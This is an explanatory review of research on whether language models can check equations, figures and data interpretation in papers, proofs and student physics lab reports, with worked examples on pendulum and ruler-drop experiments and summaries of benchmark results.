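# Can language models judge the technical reasoning and data interpretation in science writing, and where do they fail on figures and mathematics?

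## What it takes to judge the data and mathematics in a scientific text

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many now accept images as well as text and are called multimodal models. Teachers, journal editors and conference organisers have begun using them to assess lab reports, research papers and mathematical proofs. Much of what matters in such writing is quantitative. A reader has to interpret the graphs, follow the equations, check how the writer handled uncertainty, and decide whether the numbers support the conclusion. How well can a language model do this?

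Recent models find many errors in equations and numbers but do far worse on conflicts that involve a figure. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, and the best system found 76% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked six multimodal models to review 31 complete manuscripts, each with a documented conflict between a figure or table and the text. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure and 3.3% stated what was wrong with it, under a grading scheme that Zhang and colleagues found too lenient. Models also raise false mathematical objections. On papers to which Zubeldia and colleagues had added no errors, 30% of the stronger systems' mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in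 machine learning. Neither test included the newest models, so these rates have probably changed.

### Where models already do this work

Language model use is easiest to count in peer review, where other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put its 2026 reviewers under one of two rules: no language models at all, or language models only for understanding papers and polishing the reviewer's own prose. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed participants afterwards and received 1,486 responses. Of the reviewers allowed to use models, 91.5% reported doing so, compared with 22.5% of those under the ban. The second figure may be low because the organisers excluded people they had caught breaking the ban. The most common uses were editing and understanding the paper,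 rather than judging it. Still, 36.5% of the reviewers with permission admitted to at least one forbidden use, and those uses leave judgement to the model.

Some conference organisers run the models themselves. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). AAAI is continuing the practice for its 2027 conference, where the model will give no ratings and people will make every decision. Google offered a checking tool to authors at ICML and at a theoretical computer science conference, and the tool checked more than 4,700 submissions before the deadlines (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). Those authors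 often complained that the tool had marked a sound argument as wrong, which was one of their most frequent complaints.

### Four tasks

A simple school experiment shows what this work involves. A student hangs a weight on strings of different length *L*, measures the period *T* of the swing for each, and plots *T*² against *L*. Theory gives *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the points should lie on a straight line, and the student can calculate *g* from its slope.

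To check the result, a marker has to read values from the graph. Two points on the fitted line, 0.8 s² at 0.2 m and 4.0 s² at 1.0 m, give a slope of 4.0 s²/m and *g* ≈ 9.9 m/s². A marker who misreads the upper point as 4.4 s² gets 8.8 m/s² and may penalise a good measurement.

A reader can follow the derivation without the figure. Squaring the formula gives *T*² = 4π²*L*/*g*, so the slope of *T*² against *L* is 4π²/*g*, and *g* = 4π²/slope. If a student writes *g* = slope/4π², a reader can catch the mistake from the units, because the answer comes out in s²/m instead of m/s².

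A judge must also check whether two parts of the text agree. If the student writes that the longest string measured 1.2 m but the last point on the graph is at 1.0 m, either could be right, and only a reader who compares them will notice the mismatch. When one of the two parts is a figure, the error is a figure-text contradiction. Zhang and colleagues give a real example in which a certain setup took written text as input according to the caption, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it. They divide the task into choosing which figures and claims to check, matching a particular arrow or curve to the clause that makes a claim about it, and comparing the two. The manuscripts in their set have a median length of 17 pages, with no indication of which figure to check, and choosing the right one turns out to be a large part of the difficulty.

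Finally, a marker must decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The student concludes that the period does not depend on the mass of the weight. This is true for small swings, but the student used the same weight throughout, so the data cannot show it. The report can contain this error even if every number and equation in it is correct, and a marker who knows the physics is, if anything, more likely to miss it because the conclusion is true.

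### Solving a problem and noticing a mistake

A language model's ability to solve mathematics problems is loosely associated with its ability to find mistakes in other people's solutions. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve mathematics problems and, separately, find the first wrong step in written solutions to the same problems, or report that there was none. On the harder problem set, GPT-5 correctly judged 70.5% of solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6% of solutions to problems it had not. Part of that gap is presumably because some problems are easier both to solve and to judge.

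The models' overall scores for finding errors are very low, but may understate their ability because a reply counted only if it gave the exact step number. On a solution for tan 315°, GPT-4 identified the same mistake as the human annotator, a wrong claim about signs in the fourth quadrant, but lost the point for calling it step 3 when the label was step 2. The dataset numbers its steps from zero, so the model may have counted from one. The scoring probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty, though. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the error in a wrong solution even when they were also given a correct one.

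Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, separate the two abilities more cleanly. They wrote mechanics problems in pairs, with a sound version and a flawed version in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible, and they did not warn the models. One pair concerns a beam on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge at that end reads 2.84 mm downward. Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact and based the rest of its calculation on it. Among models of middling strength, skill at solving sound problems poorly predicted whether a model would reject flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only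 7.

Three newer models let only 12 of 90 flawed problems through. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem, but still marked the original as "solved". Software that reads only the status would miss the flaw, which a person would find by reading the whole reply.

Checking a solution can be hard even for a system that can solve the problem, because it has to follow someone else's reasoning and question each step. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors in cases where models accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it invented the missing justification itself and passed the proof as if the writer had supplied it, an error that greater mathematical skill might well encourage. Stricter grading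 is not a simple fix, since a prompt that enforced it step by step led models to reject many correct proofs.

### From PDF to judgement

Most scientific texts reach the model as PDFs, which fix the position of each mark on the page but often record little about what the marks mean. One common approach is to extract plain text, either from the text layer stored in the file or by recognising characters in images of the pages (optical character recognition, or OCR). This loses the curves and data points of every graph and can garble equations. The other common approach is to give a multimodal model the pages as images, which keeps everything on the page visible but requires the model to make out small labels and thin lines. The choice can determine the result before any reasoning starts. When a contradiction was visible only in the drawn figure, the models that Zhang and colleagues restricted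 to text produced no accepted diagnosis.

The model then receives a prompt, the written request. An open-ended prompt asks for a review and lets the model decide what to examine, while a checking prompt lists what to verify and how. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, replacing a one-sentence request with detailed instructions roughly doubled what the same model found with the same tools. The model responds with either a prose review or a score, often based on a rubric, a list of criteria and the points each is worth.

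The AAAI system shows how elaborate the process can become. Biswas and colleagues resampled all images to 250 dots per inch, used OCR to convert each PDF into text with simple markup for headings, tables and formulas, and gave the model both the PDF and the text. Separate prompts covered the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. For evaluations and correctness, the model could also run Python code to test calculations. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. The whole process cost less than a dollar per paper. Authors and reviewers still reported that the system misread some equations and tables.

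### How studies measure success

A flag is a specific problem that a model reports in a paper. Suppose a paper contains 4 errors and a model raises 10 flags, of which 3 match 3 different errors. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of known errors that the model finds, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The paper's author would have to read 7 useless comments as well as the 3 correct ones.

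A model can easily detect more errors if its precision is allowed to fall. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises 10 issues per run and has a 10% chance in each run of finding the one critical error. Ten runs leave a person with about 100 issues to check, and if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is still only about 65%.

A false positive is a flag raised where nothing is wrong. The seven unmatched flags above are false positives only if the list of 4 errors is complete, and nobody can guarantee that for a real paper. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore examined the flags that models raised on clean copies, without inserted errors, and measured the share that a panel of models or a mechanical check classed as clearly false. Naik and colleagues use the same term for the share of correct proofs that a model rejects. These two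 rates can differ widely. If a model raises only two flags across 15 sound papers and one of them is false, half its flags are wrong, but it has wrongly faulted only one paper in 15.

Studies that compare scores often report a rank correlation, which measures whether two markers put the same pieces of work in the same order. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A model that gives every report 20 points too many can still reach 1. Rank correlation can also compare two abilities. Across the 14 models in Yang and Wang, the rank correlation between solving sound problems and rejecting flawed ones was 0.70.

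Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance alone would produce, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for no better than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. Two graders who each accept 5% of reviews at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both reject them. In Zhang and colleagues' study of figures, the two models that graded the reviews reached a kappa of 0.62, and two human readers of a sample reached 0.90.

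That grading step is another weak point, because someone has to decide whether a loosely worded comment matches a known error. Of the 19 reviews that the model graders had accepted and the two readers could decide on, both readers confirmed only 10. Grading can also be too strict. The original evaluation on SPOT, a collection of papers with confirmed errors, required exact keyword matches. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, so they warn against comparing their much higher detection rates with the original ones.

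### Where the known answers come from

Every one of these measures needs a known answer to compare the model with, and researchers have three main sources. The most obvious is human marks or reviews, which cover everything a reader might care about, including whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But people disagree and make mistakes. A 2021 experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS showed that whether a paper was accepted depended a lot on which reviewers it was assigned, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by well-paid experts and found that Claude's contained incorrect claims at about a third of the experts' rate. If that holds more widely, some disagreements between a model and a human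 marker come from the human's mistakes, which a model that imitated the marker perfectly would repeat.

Confirmed errata avoid this problem. They are errors that arose in ordinary research and led to a published correction or retraction, so there is little doubt that they are real. But they are scarce. Jayaram and colleagues found 26 papers in SPOT, with 29 errors, that suited a test of equations and proofs. Such a set contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, which may well be the easier ones, and the corrections may be in a model's training data. The contradictions that Zhang and colleagues used are similar. Peer reviewers had documented them, so they are also biased towards errors that human readers can see.

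Planted errors are errors that researchers insert into a sound text to test a reviewer. The researchers know exactly where each error is, can choose how many to insert and how severe to make them, and can keep a clean copy for counting false positives. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. Zubeldia and colleagues had language models insert the errors, and they acknowledge that their mix of error types may not match what occurs naturally. Planted errors are also probably easier to find, which would inflate the models' scores. When an author gets a sign wrong early in a derivation, the later lines usually carry the mistake forward, so the derivation looks consistent. A planted sign error leaves the neighbouring lines unchanged, so a checker can find it by noticing that they no longer fit.

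## Marking student physics lab reports

Teachers mark lab reports by the hundred, so researchers can compare a model's marks with human ones. In Montevideo, Abreu, Suárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mark 57 reports using the instructors' 10-point rubric (*Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics*). The model's marks barely correlated with the instructors', but two physics teachers who reviewed its comments judged 81 to 89% of them correct, depending on the part of the rubric. Many of the problems arose before the model began marking, when software converted the PDFs to text.

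### The ruler experiment

The reports came from a second-year engineering course at the Universidad de la República that enrols about 300 students. The students work in pairs. One holds a 50 cm ruler upright and lets go without warning, and the other catches it as quickly as possible. The distance *y* that the ruler falls gives the reaction time *t*, because an object falling from rest covers *y* = ½*gt*². Each pair repeats the drop many times, plots the distances as a histogram, fits a bell curve to it, and works out a reaction time with its uncertainty. Every pair has its own data, so a marker cannot simply compare the result with a model answer, as they could for an exam problem.

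Abreu and colleagues drew the 57 reports at random from 150 that students submitted in 2025. One program extracted the text layer of each PDF and another recognised characters inside the figures. GPT-5.4 received only this extracted text from each report, along with the rubric and a checklist that covered equations, graphs, significant figures, uncertainties and the fit between data and conclusions. The researchers had tried giving whole PDFs to a multimodal model, but it read small figures, embedded equations and poor scans inconsistently. They preferred extracted text because it was more stable and they could trace what the model had been given.

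The rank correlation between the model's marks and the instructors' was 0.38. The model's marks averaged 7.91 and the instructors' averaged 8.63. The mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two marks, was 1.01 points.

Two of the authors, both experienced teachers of introductory lab physics, then sorted the model's comments into three groups. Correct comments addressed the right aspect and justified the score with evidence from the report. Superficial comments, such as "the theory is present", were plausible but assessed nothing specific. Invalid comments had no support in the original PDF. The teachers split the invalid comments into those in which the model reported that it could not read something and those in which it judged confidently from damaged or incomplete text.

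| Rubric item | Correct | Superficial | Invalid | Invalid, problem declared | Invalid, problem undeclared | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 255 |
| Theoretical background | 89% | 8% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 335 |
| Experimental setup | 84% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 360 |
| Data analysis | 84% | 5% | 10% | 4% | 6% | 820 |
| Conclusions | 85% | 5% | 11% | 2% | 9% | 252 |
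| Overall assessment | 81% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 739 |

The table contains at least one mistake. Correct, superficial and invalid comments should add up to 100% in each row, but for theoretical background they add up to 103%. Rounding three figures can change their total by at most 1.5 points, so it cannot explain this. The table also conflicts with the paper's text. According to the text, the overall assessment was most affected by evidence the model could not retrieve, but in the table it was the conclusions, at 11%, followed by data analysis at 10%. Some passages quoted as examples of missing evidence mention a sensor and a velocity–time graph, neither of which belongs to the ruler experiment as described. These problems don't overturn the general pattern, but a difference of two or three points between rows means little.

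### Why correct comments did not produce matching marks

The counts in the table add up to 2,761 comments, or about 48 per report. On average, roughly 41 of those were correct, 4 were superficial, and 3 or 4 were invalid. The invalid comments made up only 7% of the total, but three or four unfounded criticisms in every report can easily lower a student's mark by a point, which is a large difference when most reports score well.

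Correct comments can also come with the wrong number of points. The teachers classified the model's comments but did not mark the reports again. GPT-5.4 sometimes noted that students had skipped the intermediate numbers in a calculation. Two markers could write that same comment, and one might deduct nothing while the other deducts half a point. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to small differences in strictness that add up across the rubric.

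They also do not discuss errors that the model misses. A missed error produces no comment, so it cannot lower the share of correct comments. The 81 to 89% is therefore closer to precision than to a detection rate. A model could make 48 accurate comments about a report and miss the one mistake for which the instructor took off two points.

Even when a model notices a serious mistake, the total mark on a long rubric may barely change. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) planted errors in copies of one data-science project, one error per copy, and had seven models mark each copy three times on a 26-item rubric. Putting a wrong main result in the headline lowered the average mark from 95% to 92%. Claiming a causal effect when the analysis had only estimated an association lowered it to 93%. When the same model marked the same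 project repeatedly, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average, so a teacher who saw only the total from one marking would probably not notice either error.

### How much the correlation of 0.38 tells us

The low correlation of 0.38 should be interpreted cautiously. The instructors' average mark was 8.63 out of 10, so at least half of the reports must have scored above 7.2. When marks are this close together, small disagreements change the ranking. If the true quality of the reports varied with a standard deviation of half a point, and two equally competent markers each made independent errors with the same standard deviation, their marks would correlate at only about 0.5. The sample of 57 reports is also small, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.58.

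Part of the mean absolute error is a constant offset, since the model's marks averaged 0.72 points below the instructors'. Together, the two figures imply that about 86% of the total error came from reports that the model marked more harshly than the instructors did. Adding 0.72 to every mark would remove the average difference but leave the rank correlation at 0.38.

Results from newer models show that marking too low and failing to tell good work from bad are separate problems. Alexander also compared the seven models with teaching assistants on student data-science projects, using rubric items worth 100 points in total. GPT-6 Sol marked the 56 projects an average of 48.1 points lower than the assistants did. Its mean absolute error was also 48.1, so it never gave a project a higher mark than the assistant had, but its marks still had a correlation of 0.61 with the assistants'. Claude Opus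 5.5 marked 41.2 points lower and had the highest correlation, 0.74. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 marked only 6.3 points lower, but it had the lowest correlation, 0.46, on the 50 projects for which it has results. A teacher who chose a marking tool by its average mark would therefore have picked the model that was worst at telling good projects from bad. All of these models worked from text alone, without the figures.

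The biggest gap in the Montevideo result is that Abreu and colleagues do not report how well the instructors agree with one another. The marks were the official grades, and no second marking is reported. GPT-5.4 was about as good as a second instructor if two instructors' marks on these reports would correlate at 0.4, but far worse if they would correlate at 0.8.

An engineering pilot suggests that how closely language models agree with a human marker depends heavily on who the marker is. Kim and Riley (2025), in *Exploring the Capability of Generative AI*, had Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT-4o mark 60 reports on materials testing from four classes at two American universities. In the class marked by a faculty instructor, the rank correlations were 0.82 and 0.83. In the two classes marked by undergraduate assistants, they were as low as 0.52 for Copilot and 0.46 for ChatGPT-4o. Those two classes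 had only ten reports each and came from a different course with a different rubric, so the marker's experience may not fully explain the difference. But it clearly contributed in at least one case, where an undergraduate assistant ranked a report third out of ten although its stress–strain graphs were incomplete and its comparison with published values lacked statistics. ChatGPT-4o flagged the thin comparison and ranked the report last.

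### A lost square root

The failures in data analysis are easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose a pair of students drops the ruler 25 times and finds a mean distance of *y* = 0.180 m, with a standard deviation of *s* = 0.030 m. The standard deviation describes the scatter of single drops. The mean of 25 drops is more certain than any one of them, and its uncertainty, the standard error, is

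*s*/√*n* = 0.030/√25 = 0.006 m.

The reaction time follows from the mean distance:

*t* = √(2*y*/*g*) = √(2 × 0.180/9.81) = 0.192 s.

The students then have to work out how an uncertainty in distance carries over into an uncertainty in time, which is called propagation. The derivative of *t* with respect to *y* is *t*/(2*y*), so

uncertainty in *t* = *t*/(2*y*) × 0.006 m = 0.192/0.360 × 0.006 = 0.003 s.

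As a check, the 3.3% uncertainty in the distance should make the time uncertain by half as much, 1.7% or about 0.003 s, because the time depends on the square root of the distance. If the uncertainty in reading the ruler is negligible, the pair should report 0.192 ± 0.003 s.

If the software drops the root sign, the model receives *s*/*n* instead of the students' *s*/√*n*. That gives 0.030/25 = 0.0012 m, which is five times too small, and a marker who knows statistics would object. GPT-5.4 did this in one report, where it failed to recognise a square root and concluded that the students had confused the standard formula for the uncertainty of repeated measurements with *Sₙ*/*N*. The formula in the PDF was right, so the comment was a false positive.

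A model could have checked the formula by recalculating the result, provided the students wrote out their numbers. In the example, the students report 0.006, which is 0.030 divided by √25, not by 25. From this, a model could work out that the students had used the root, or at least say that the formula and the answer disagree. Better knowledge of physics would not have helped, because *s*/*n* looks the same whether the student or the software left out the root. Units don't help either, because *n* is a plain number and both versions of the formula come out in metres.

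A missing factor of 1/2 has a similar effect. GPT-5.4 sometimes had trouble identifying this factor, depending on how the students typeset the fraction. If the model reads *y* = ½*gt*² as *y* = *gt*², the same drop gives 0.135 s, and the students' correct answer of 0.192 s appears to be 41% too high.

Graphs pose a different problem because the extracted text keeps at most their labels, and small labels may be missing or unreadable. Yet the rubric has a sub-item for the histogram and its bell curve. In one case, the model wrote that it could not verify "whether the graphs include units". A pair of students who had correctly labelled their axis in centimetres might lose credit as a result.

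The Montevideo group had encountered the same problem in an earlier trial, published under the same title (Abreu, Suárez and colleagues, 2025). They used ChatGPT 5.0 on about 50 reports on pendulums and measurement errors. The model reported missing roots in formulas and absent data tables, and in several reports it faulted formulas that the students had written correctly. When the researchers instead gave it the image of a histogram directly, it described the distribution and gave a mean of 1.96 s and a standard deviation of 0.02 s, which they considered accurate. The trial has no agreement figures, but it shows a different model making the same kind of mistake on different reports.

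### Declared and undeclared failures

GPT-5.4 sometimes said that it could not see the evidence. For example, it wrote that it could not check the dimensions of an equation "due to illegible formulas". Such a comment is useless as feedback, but the teacher can use it to see what needs checking. The complaint about *Sₙ*/*N* looks like any other criticism, so the teacher can discover that it is wrong only by opening the PDF and finding the formula, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

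Undeclared failures were more common than declared ones, at roughly 120 to 90 based on the rounded percentages in the table. An average report therefore contained about two comments in which the model judged confidently from bad text. Conclusions were worst affected, with 9 of their 11 percentage points of failures undeclared, probably because a conclusion often depends on a graph several pages earlier, and a model can judge the sentence without detecting that the graph is missing.

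Apart from rounding, the declared and undeclared failures account for every invalid comment in the table, leaving almost none to attribute to a third kind of failure, in which the model reads the text correctly but gets the physics wrong. GPT-5.4 may well have made few such mistakes on a simple experiment. But the teachers subdivided invalid comments only by how the evidence had gone missing, so they could have counted reasoning mistakes in the same two columns. The study is good evidence that extraction causes errors and weaker evidence that the model's reasoning was otherwise sound.

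### Asking again

To investigate the failures, Abreu and colleagues questioned the model about some of the reports that had received invalid comments. They asked about one rubric item at a time, directed the model to a particular equation or figure, and asked again when the reply was insufficient. In the cases they reviewed, the model then took the evidence into account and the problem disappeared.

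This supports the idea that GPT-5.4 had the necessary knowledge but lacked the evidence. It doesn't show much about how well the method would work in general. The researchers chose cases that had already failed and do not say how many they tried. They also knew what the model should find and could keep asking until it did. A fairer test would include comments that were right the first time, to see whether the model abandons them when a teacher questions them. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from the model having better access to the equations and images in conversation.

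In September 2026, three of the four researchers, Abreu, Stari and Martí, drew on their experience to advise teachers in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports*. They recommend that a model first comment on all the reports in a batch. The teacher then picks out comments that look superficial, invalid or dependent on hard-to-read evidence and checks them against the original report, questioning the model about specific equations or graphs where necessary. They say teachers can accept comments on the objectives after a general look, but should review calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties by hand and use the overall assessment only for orientation.

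They also recommend that students submit high-resolution PDFs, write equations with an equation editor instead of pasting them in as images, and put readable axis labels, units and legends inside each figure. The prompt, they advise, should require the model to quote the report in support of each score and to flag anything it cannot verify.

Quotations should help with superficial comments, because a teacher can see at once whether the quoted passage supports the score. Asking the model to report what it cannot read will probably help less with the most troublesome cases. A model can flag a string of garbled symbols as unreadable, but *s*/*n* is a legible formula. The second step of the workflow has the same weakness, because a failure the model doesn't report won't look like a case that needs attention.

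Abreu and colleagues also suggest using the model to find difficulties that many students share, so that the teacher can discuss them with the whole class. This is sensible, but extraction errors could mislead the teacher here too. Students on one course tend to write the same formulas in the same word processor. If the extraction software drops the square root from most of their reports, the model will report a widespread misconception about standard errors that none of the students has.

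### Trials on other lab reports

The University of Birmingham's *Exploring AI for Marking Chemistry Reports* compares two ways of giving student reports to a model. Extracting the text first damaged scientific notation and separated tables and figures from their context, and the resulting feedback was "limited and often misleading". Uploading the original PDFs to OpenAI's system worked much better. The university then processed about 220 reports this way in under five minutes, compared with an estimated 18 hours for a manual review. The feedback still lacked the depth of a subject expert's, and repeated runs on the same report sometimes gave different results. The paper gives no agreement figures. OpenAI's system also extracted the text itself, so the improvement may have come from better extraction rather than from processing the pages as images.

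In *Prompting Better Feedback*, Mills, Mizouri and Peach (2025) built a version of ChatGPT at Durham that gave first-year physics students feedback on their reports, but no marks. They told it not to comment on the scientific content, graphs or figures, and they converted the reports to Word files because it could not read PDFs reliably. Academic staff checked the feedback before it went out. The 15 participating students liked the feedback but still rated its accuracy lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for usefulness, clarity and practicality. Under these instructions, the tool could not check whether students' uncertainties were right, although in an earlier Durham survey only 25% of first-year students had felt confident about the error appendix, the lowest figure for any part of the report.

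In *AI-Generated Formative Feedback for Engineering Lab Reports*, Pyle, Ross and Nassehi (2026) at Bristol split the rubric into 33 narrow pass-or-fail criteria and gave a small model, Phi-4, only the relevant section of text for each one. The model agreed with human judgement on most criteria, such as whether the abstract describes the aim. The exceptions included judging whether the student had misidentified any sources of error, which requires knowledge of the experiment that is hard to put into a prompt. The model could not see figures or tables, so criteria about them will need one that can. The agreement is a qualitative impression, reported without a number, but it fits the Montevideo results, in which the simplest item, the objectives, was the only one without invalid comments.

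Kim and Riley also found that the chatbots had more trouble where the marking depended on data. In one class of 20, the two chatbots differed from the teaching assistant by 8 to 9% on technical background and by 20 to 21% on data analysis. The teaching assistant ranked one report 12th, while Copilot ranked it 4th and ChatGPT-4o 6th. Its well-written introduction and procedure filled nearly half its pages, but it did not interpret its tables and graphs, and its conclusion was one sentence long. In another class, the instructor seems to have been more generous than the chatbots, ranking a report 9th although it had no stress–strain curves, a basic requirement of the lab. The chatbots ranked it 17th and 14th.

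Across all 60 reports, the rank correlations were 0.79 for Copilot and 0.76 for ChatGPT-4o, about twice the Montevideo figure, even though both tools are older than GPT-5.4. The marks in these classes covered a much larger part of the scale, which probably explains some of the difference.

*A RAG-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (Abbi, Skouri and Raoufi, 2026) describes a trial in Marrakech in which GPT-4o graded the extracted text of 56 electrical engineering reports, using the lab instructions, course materials and reference solutions. The model's grades correlated at 0.988 with the instructors', and 50 of the 56 were within five points. The reference solutions may well help a lot, because the model can compare a student's values with the expected ones. But the system did not interpret plots or circuit diagrams, so such a high correlation is surprising if the instructors gave any weight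 to them. In normal use, an instructor sees the proposed grade before deciding the final one. If the trial worked that way, the model's grades could have influenced the marks they were compared with. The published error figures imply that at least 88% of the grades differed, so the instructors did not simply copy them. Grading time fell from 7 minutes to 90 seconds per report, which leaves little time to check a formula against the PDF.

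Letting the model see the graph removes the extraction problem, but the model can then give marks for features the graph doesn't clearly show. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) generated artificial student answers to four exercises on graphs of motion. They distorted correct graphs for GPT-5.1 to grade, and gradually transformed graphs from other exercises into the right answer for GPT-6 Astra. In one exercise, students graph the velocity of a car that drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. The stop is worth 4 of the 10 points and requires the line to stay at zero for a while. One badly distorted answer received full marks even though its lines were broken and branching, with no clear zero level, so nobody could tell whether the car had stopped.

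The same system deducted substantial credit for other distorted graphs, and some of the models' explanations correctly distinguished a car that stops for a few seconds from one whose velocity only passes through zero. The rubric contributed to the uncertainty about partial credit because it required, for example, a velocity above 0.1 without saying what 0.1 meant on an axis with no numbers. Zammel and colleagues examined selected cases and did not estimate how often a bad graph gets full marks. They advise instructors to review every score, including perfect ones, which a teacher who checks only deductions or student complaints would miss.

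## Reading charts, tables and laboratory images

When a model misjudges a graph, it has either misread the graph or reasoned badly about what it read. In the pendulum example, misreading a point is a perception error, and using the wrong formula for *g* is a reasoning error. Giving the model the numbers behind the graph would prevent the perception error but not the reasoning error.

In most tests from 2025 and 2026, misreading the image was a bigger problem than faulty reasoning, at least on questions that a trained person finds routine. On harder problems, even a correct description of the image often helped little. The published percentages for each type of error are less certain than they look, because someone has to infer from a model's written answer what went wrong.

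### Laboratory images

Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, asked ten multimodal models 161 questions about images that life scientists use at work. The images include gels, where proteins appear as bands in parallel lanes, and flow cytometry plots, where each dot is a cell or a piece of debris. They also include microscope pictures, evolutionary trees, molecular structures and maps of plasmids, which are small loops of DNA. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, wrote the questions. At least one other specialist then answered each question without seeing the original answer, and Lau and colleagues kept the question only if the experts agreed or reached a consensus.

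One question is where on the horizontal axis of a flow cytometry plot to draw the line between two clusters of living cells. The right answer is about 1,000,000, where there are few cells between the clusters. Claude Opus 5 chose 100,000, which separates debris from living cells.

The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5% of the questions correctly. Each model tried every question three times, and none got more than 17% right on all three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on evolutionary trees, at 43.5%, but scored only 15.9% on counting cells and colonies, where a count that was off by one earned nothing. Lau and colleagues don't give a score for specialists working alone. It would presumably be high, since the team discarded questions on which specialists could not agree, but the specialists took an average of 16 minutes per question, including writing a justification.

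Lau and colleagues then had another language model sort the failures into seven categories. The shares below are the lowest and highest among the ten models.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quantification error | 28.2–41.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol counted 5 outlined cells lying wholly inside a picture that contained 6. |
| Incorrect value or feature selection | 12.9–26.3% | Four models ranked two lanes of a protein gel as equal, although one was 5% stronger. |
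| Overlooked evidence | 12.0–20.7% | Five of nine models found the blood vessels in one tissue image but missed those in another. |
| Representation misinterpretation | 14.0–21.8% | On a plasmid map, every model chose a site inside a segment that the DNA fragment should have contained whole. |
| Quantitative reasoning error | 3.8–10.7% | Claude Opus 5 gave the mass of a DNA molecule as 2571.6 daltons instead of 2585.7. |
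| Misapplied scientific principle | 2.3–6.4% | Mistral Medium 3.5 counted a contact in a protein as electrostatic, although the diagram marked it as hydrophobic. |
| Fabricated finding | 0–4.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the three correct hydrogen bonds and three more that did not exist. |

The first four categories cover reading and interpreting the image, and they account for 83 to 93% of each model's failures. This is weak evidence that perception is the main problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the failures without seeing the images. It had only the question, the correct answer and the failed reply. It was also instructed to avoid generic labels such as "raw perception" and to treat a counting error as a lack of knowledge about which objects to count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the right criterion for which cells to count but still missed one, so its error doesn't fit the definition of the category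 it was assigned.

Two of the examples classed as reasoning failures look more like misreadings. Claude Opus 5 did its arithmetic correctly but left a methyl group out of the formula, which accounts for the missing 14 daltons. Mistral Medium 3.5 contradicted the diagram's legend. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to find the smallest named group on an evolutionary tree that contained both *Salmonella enterica* and the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*. It answered Enterobacteriaceae, but the tree showed Enterobacterales. Lau and colleagues think it relied on how close the names were on the page. But biologists used to place *Yersinia* in Enterobacteriaceae, so the answer may have come from its training data instead. The 83 to 93% is therefore best understood as the share of failures in which the model misdescribed the image, whether from poor perception or from a lack of knowledge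 about what to look for.

Lau and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they let seven of the models write and run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% and Kimi K3's from 20.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% with the better of two set-ups. Only the weakest of the seven, GLM-4.6V, got worse. A closer look would not have helped this much if the models' only problem had been a lack of biological knowledge. Some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning, since these runs used 10 to 432 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Measuring software also helps with differences that are hard for anyone to see, such as the 5% difference between the two lanes of the gel. Even the most expensive set-up averaged about a dollar per attempt, which is cheap compared with 16 minutes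 of a specialist's time, although Lau and colleagues emphasise the extra cost.

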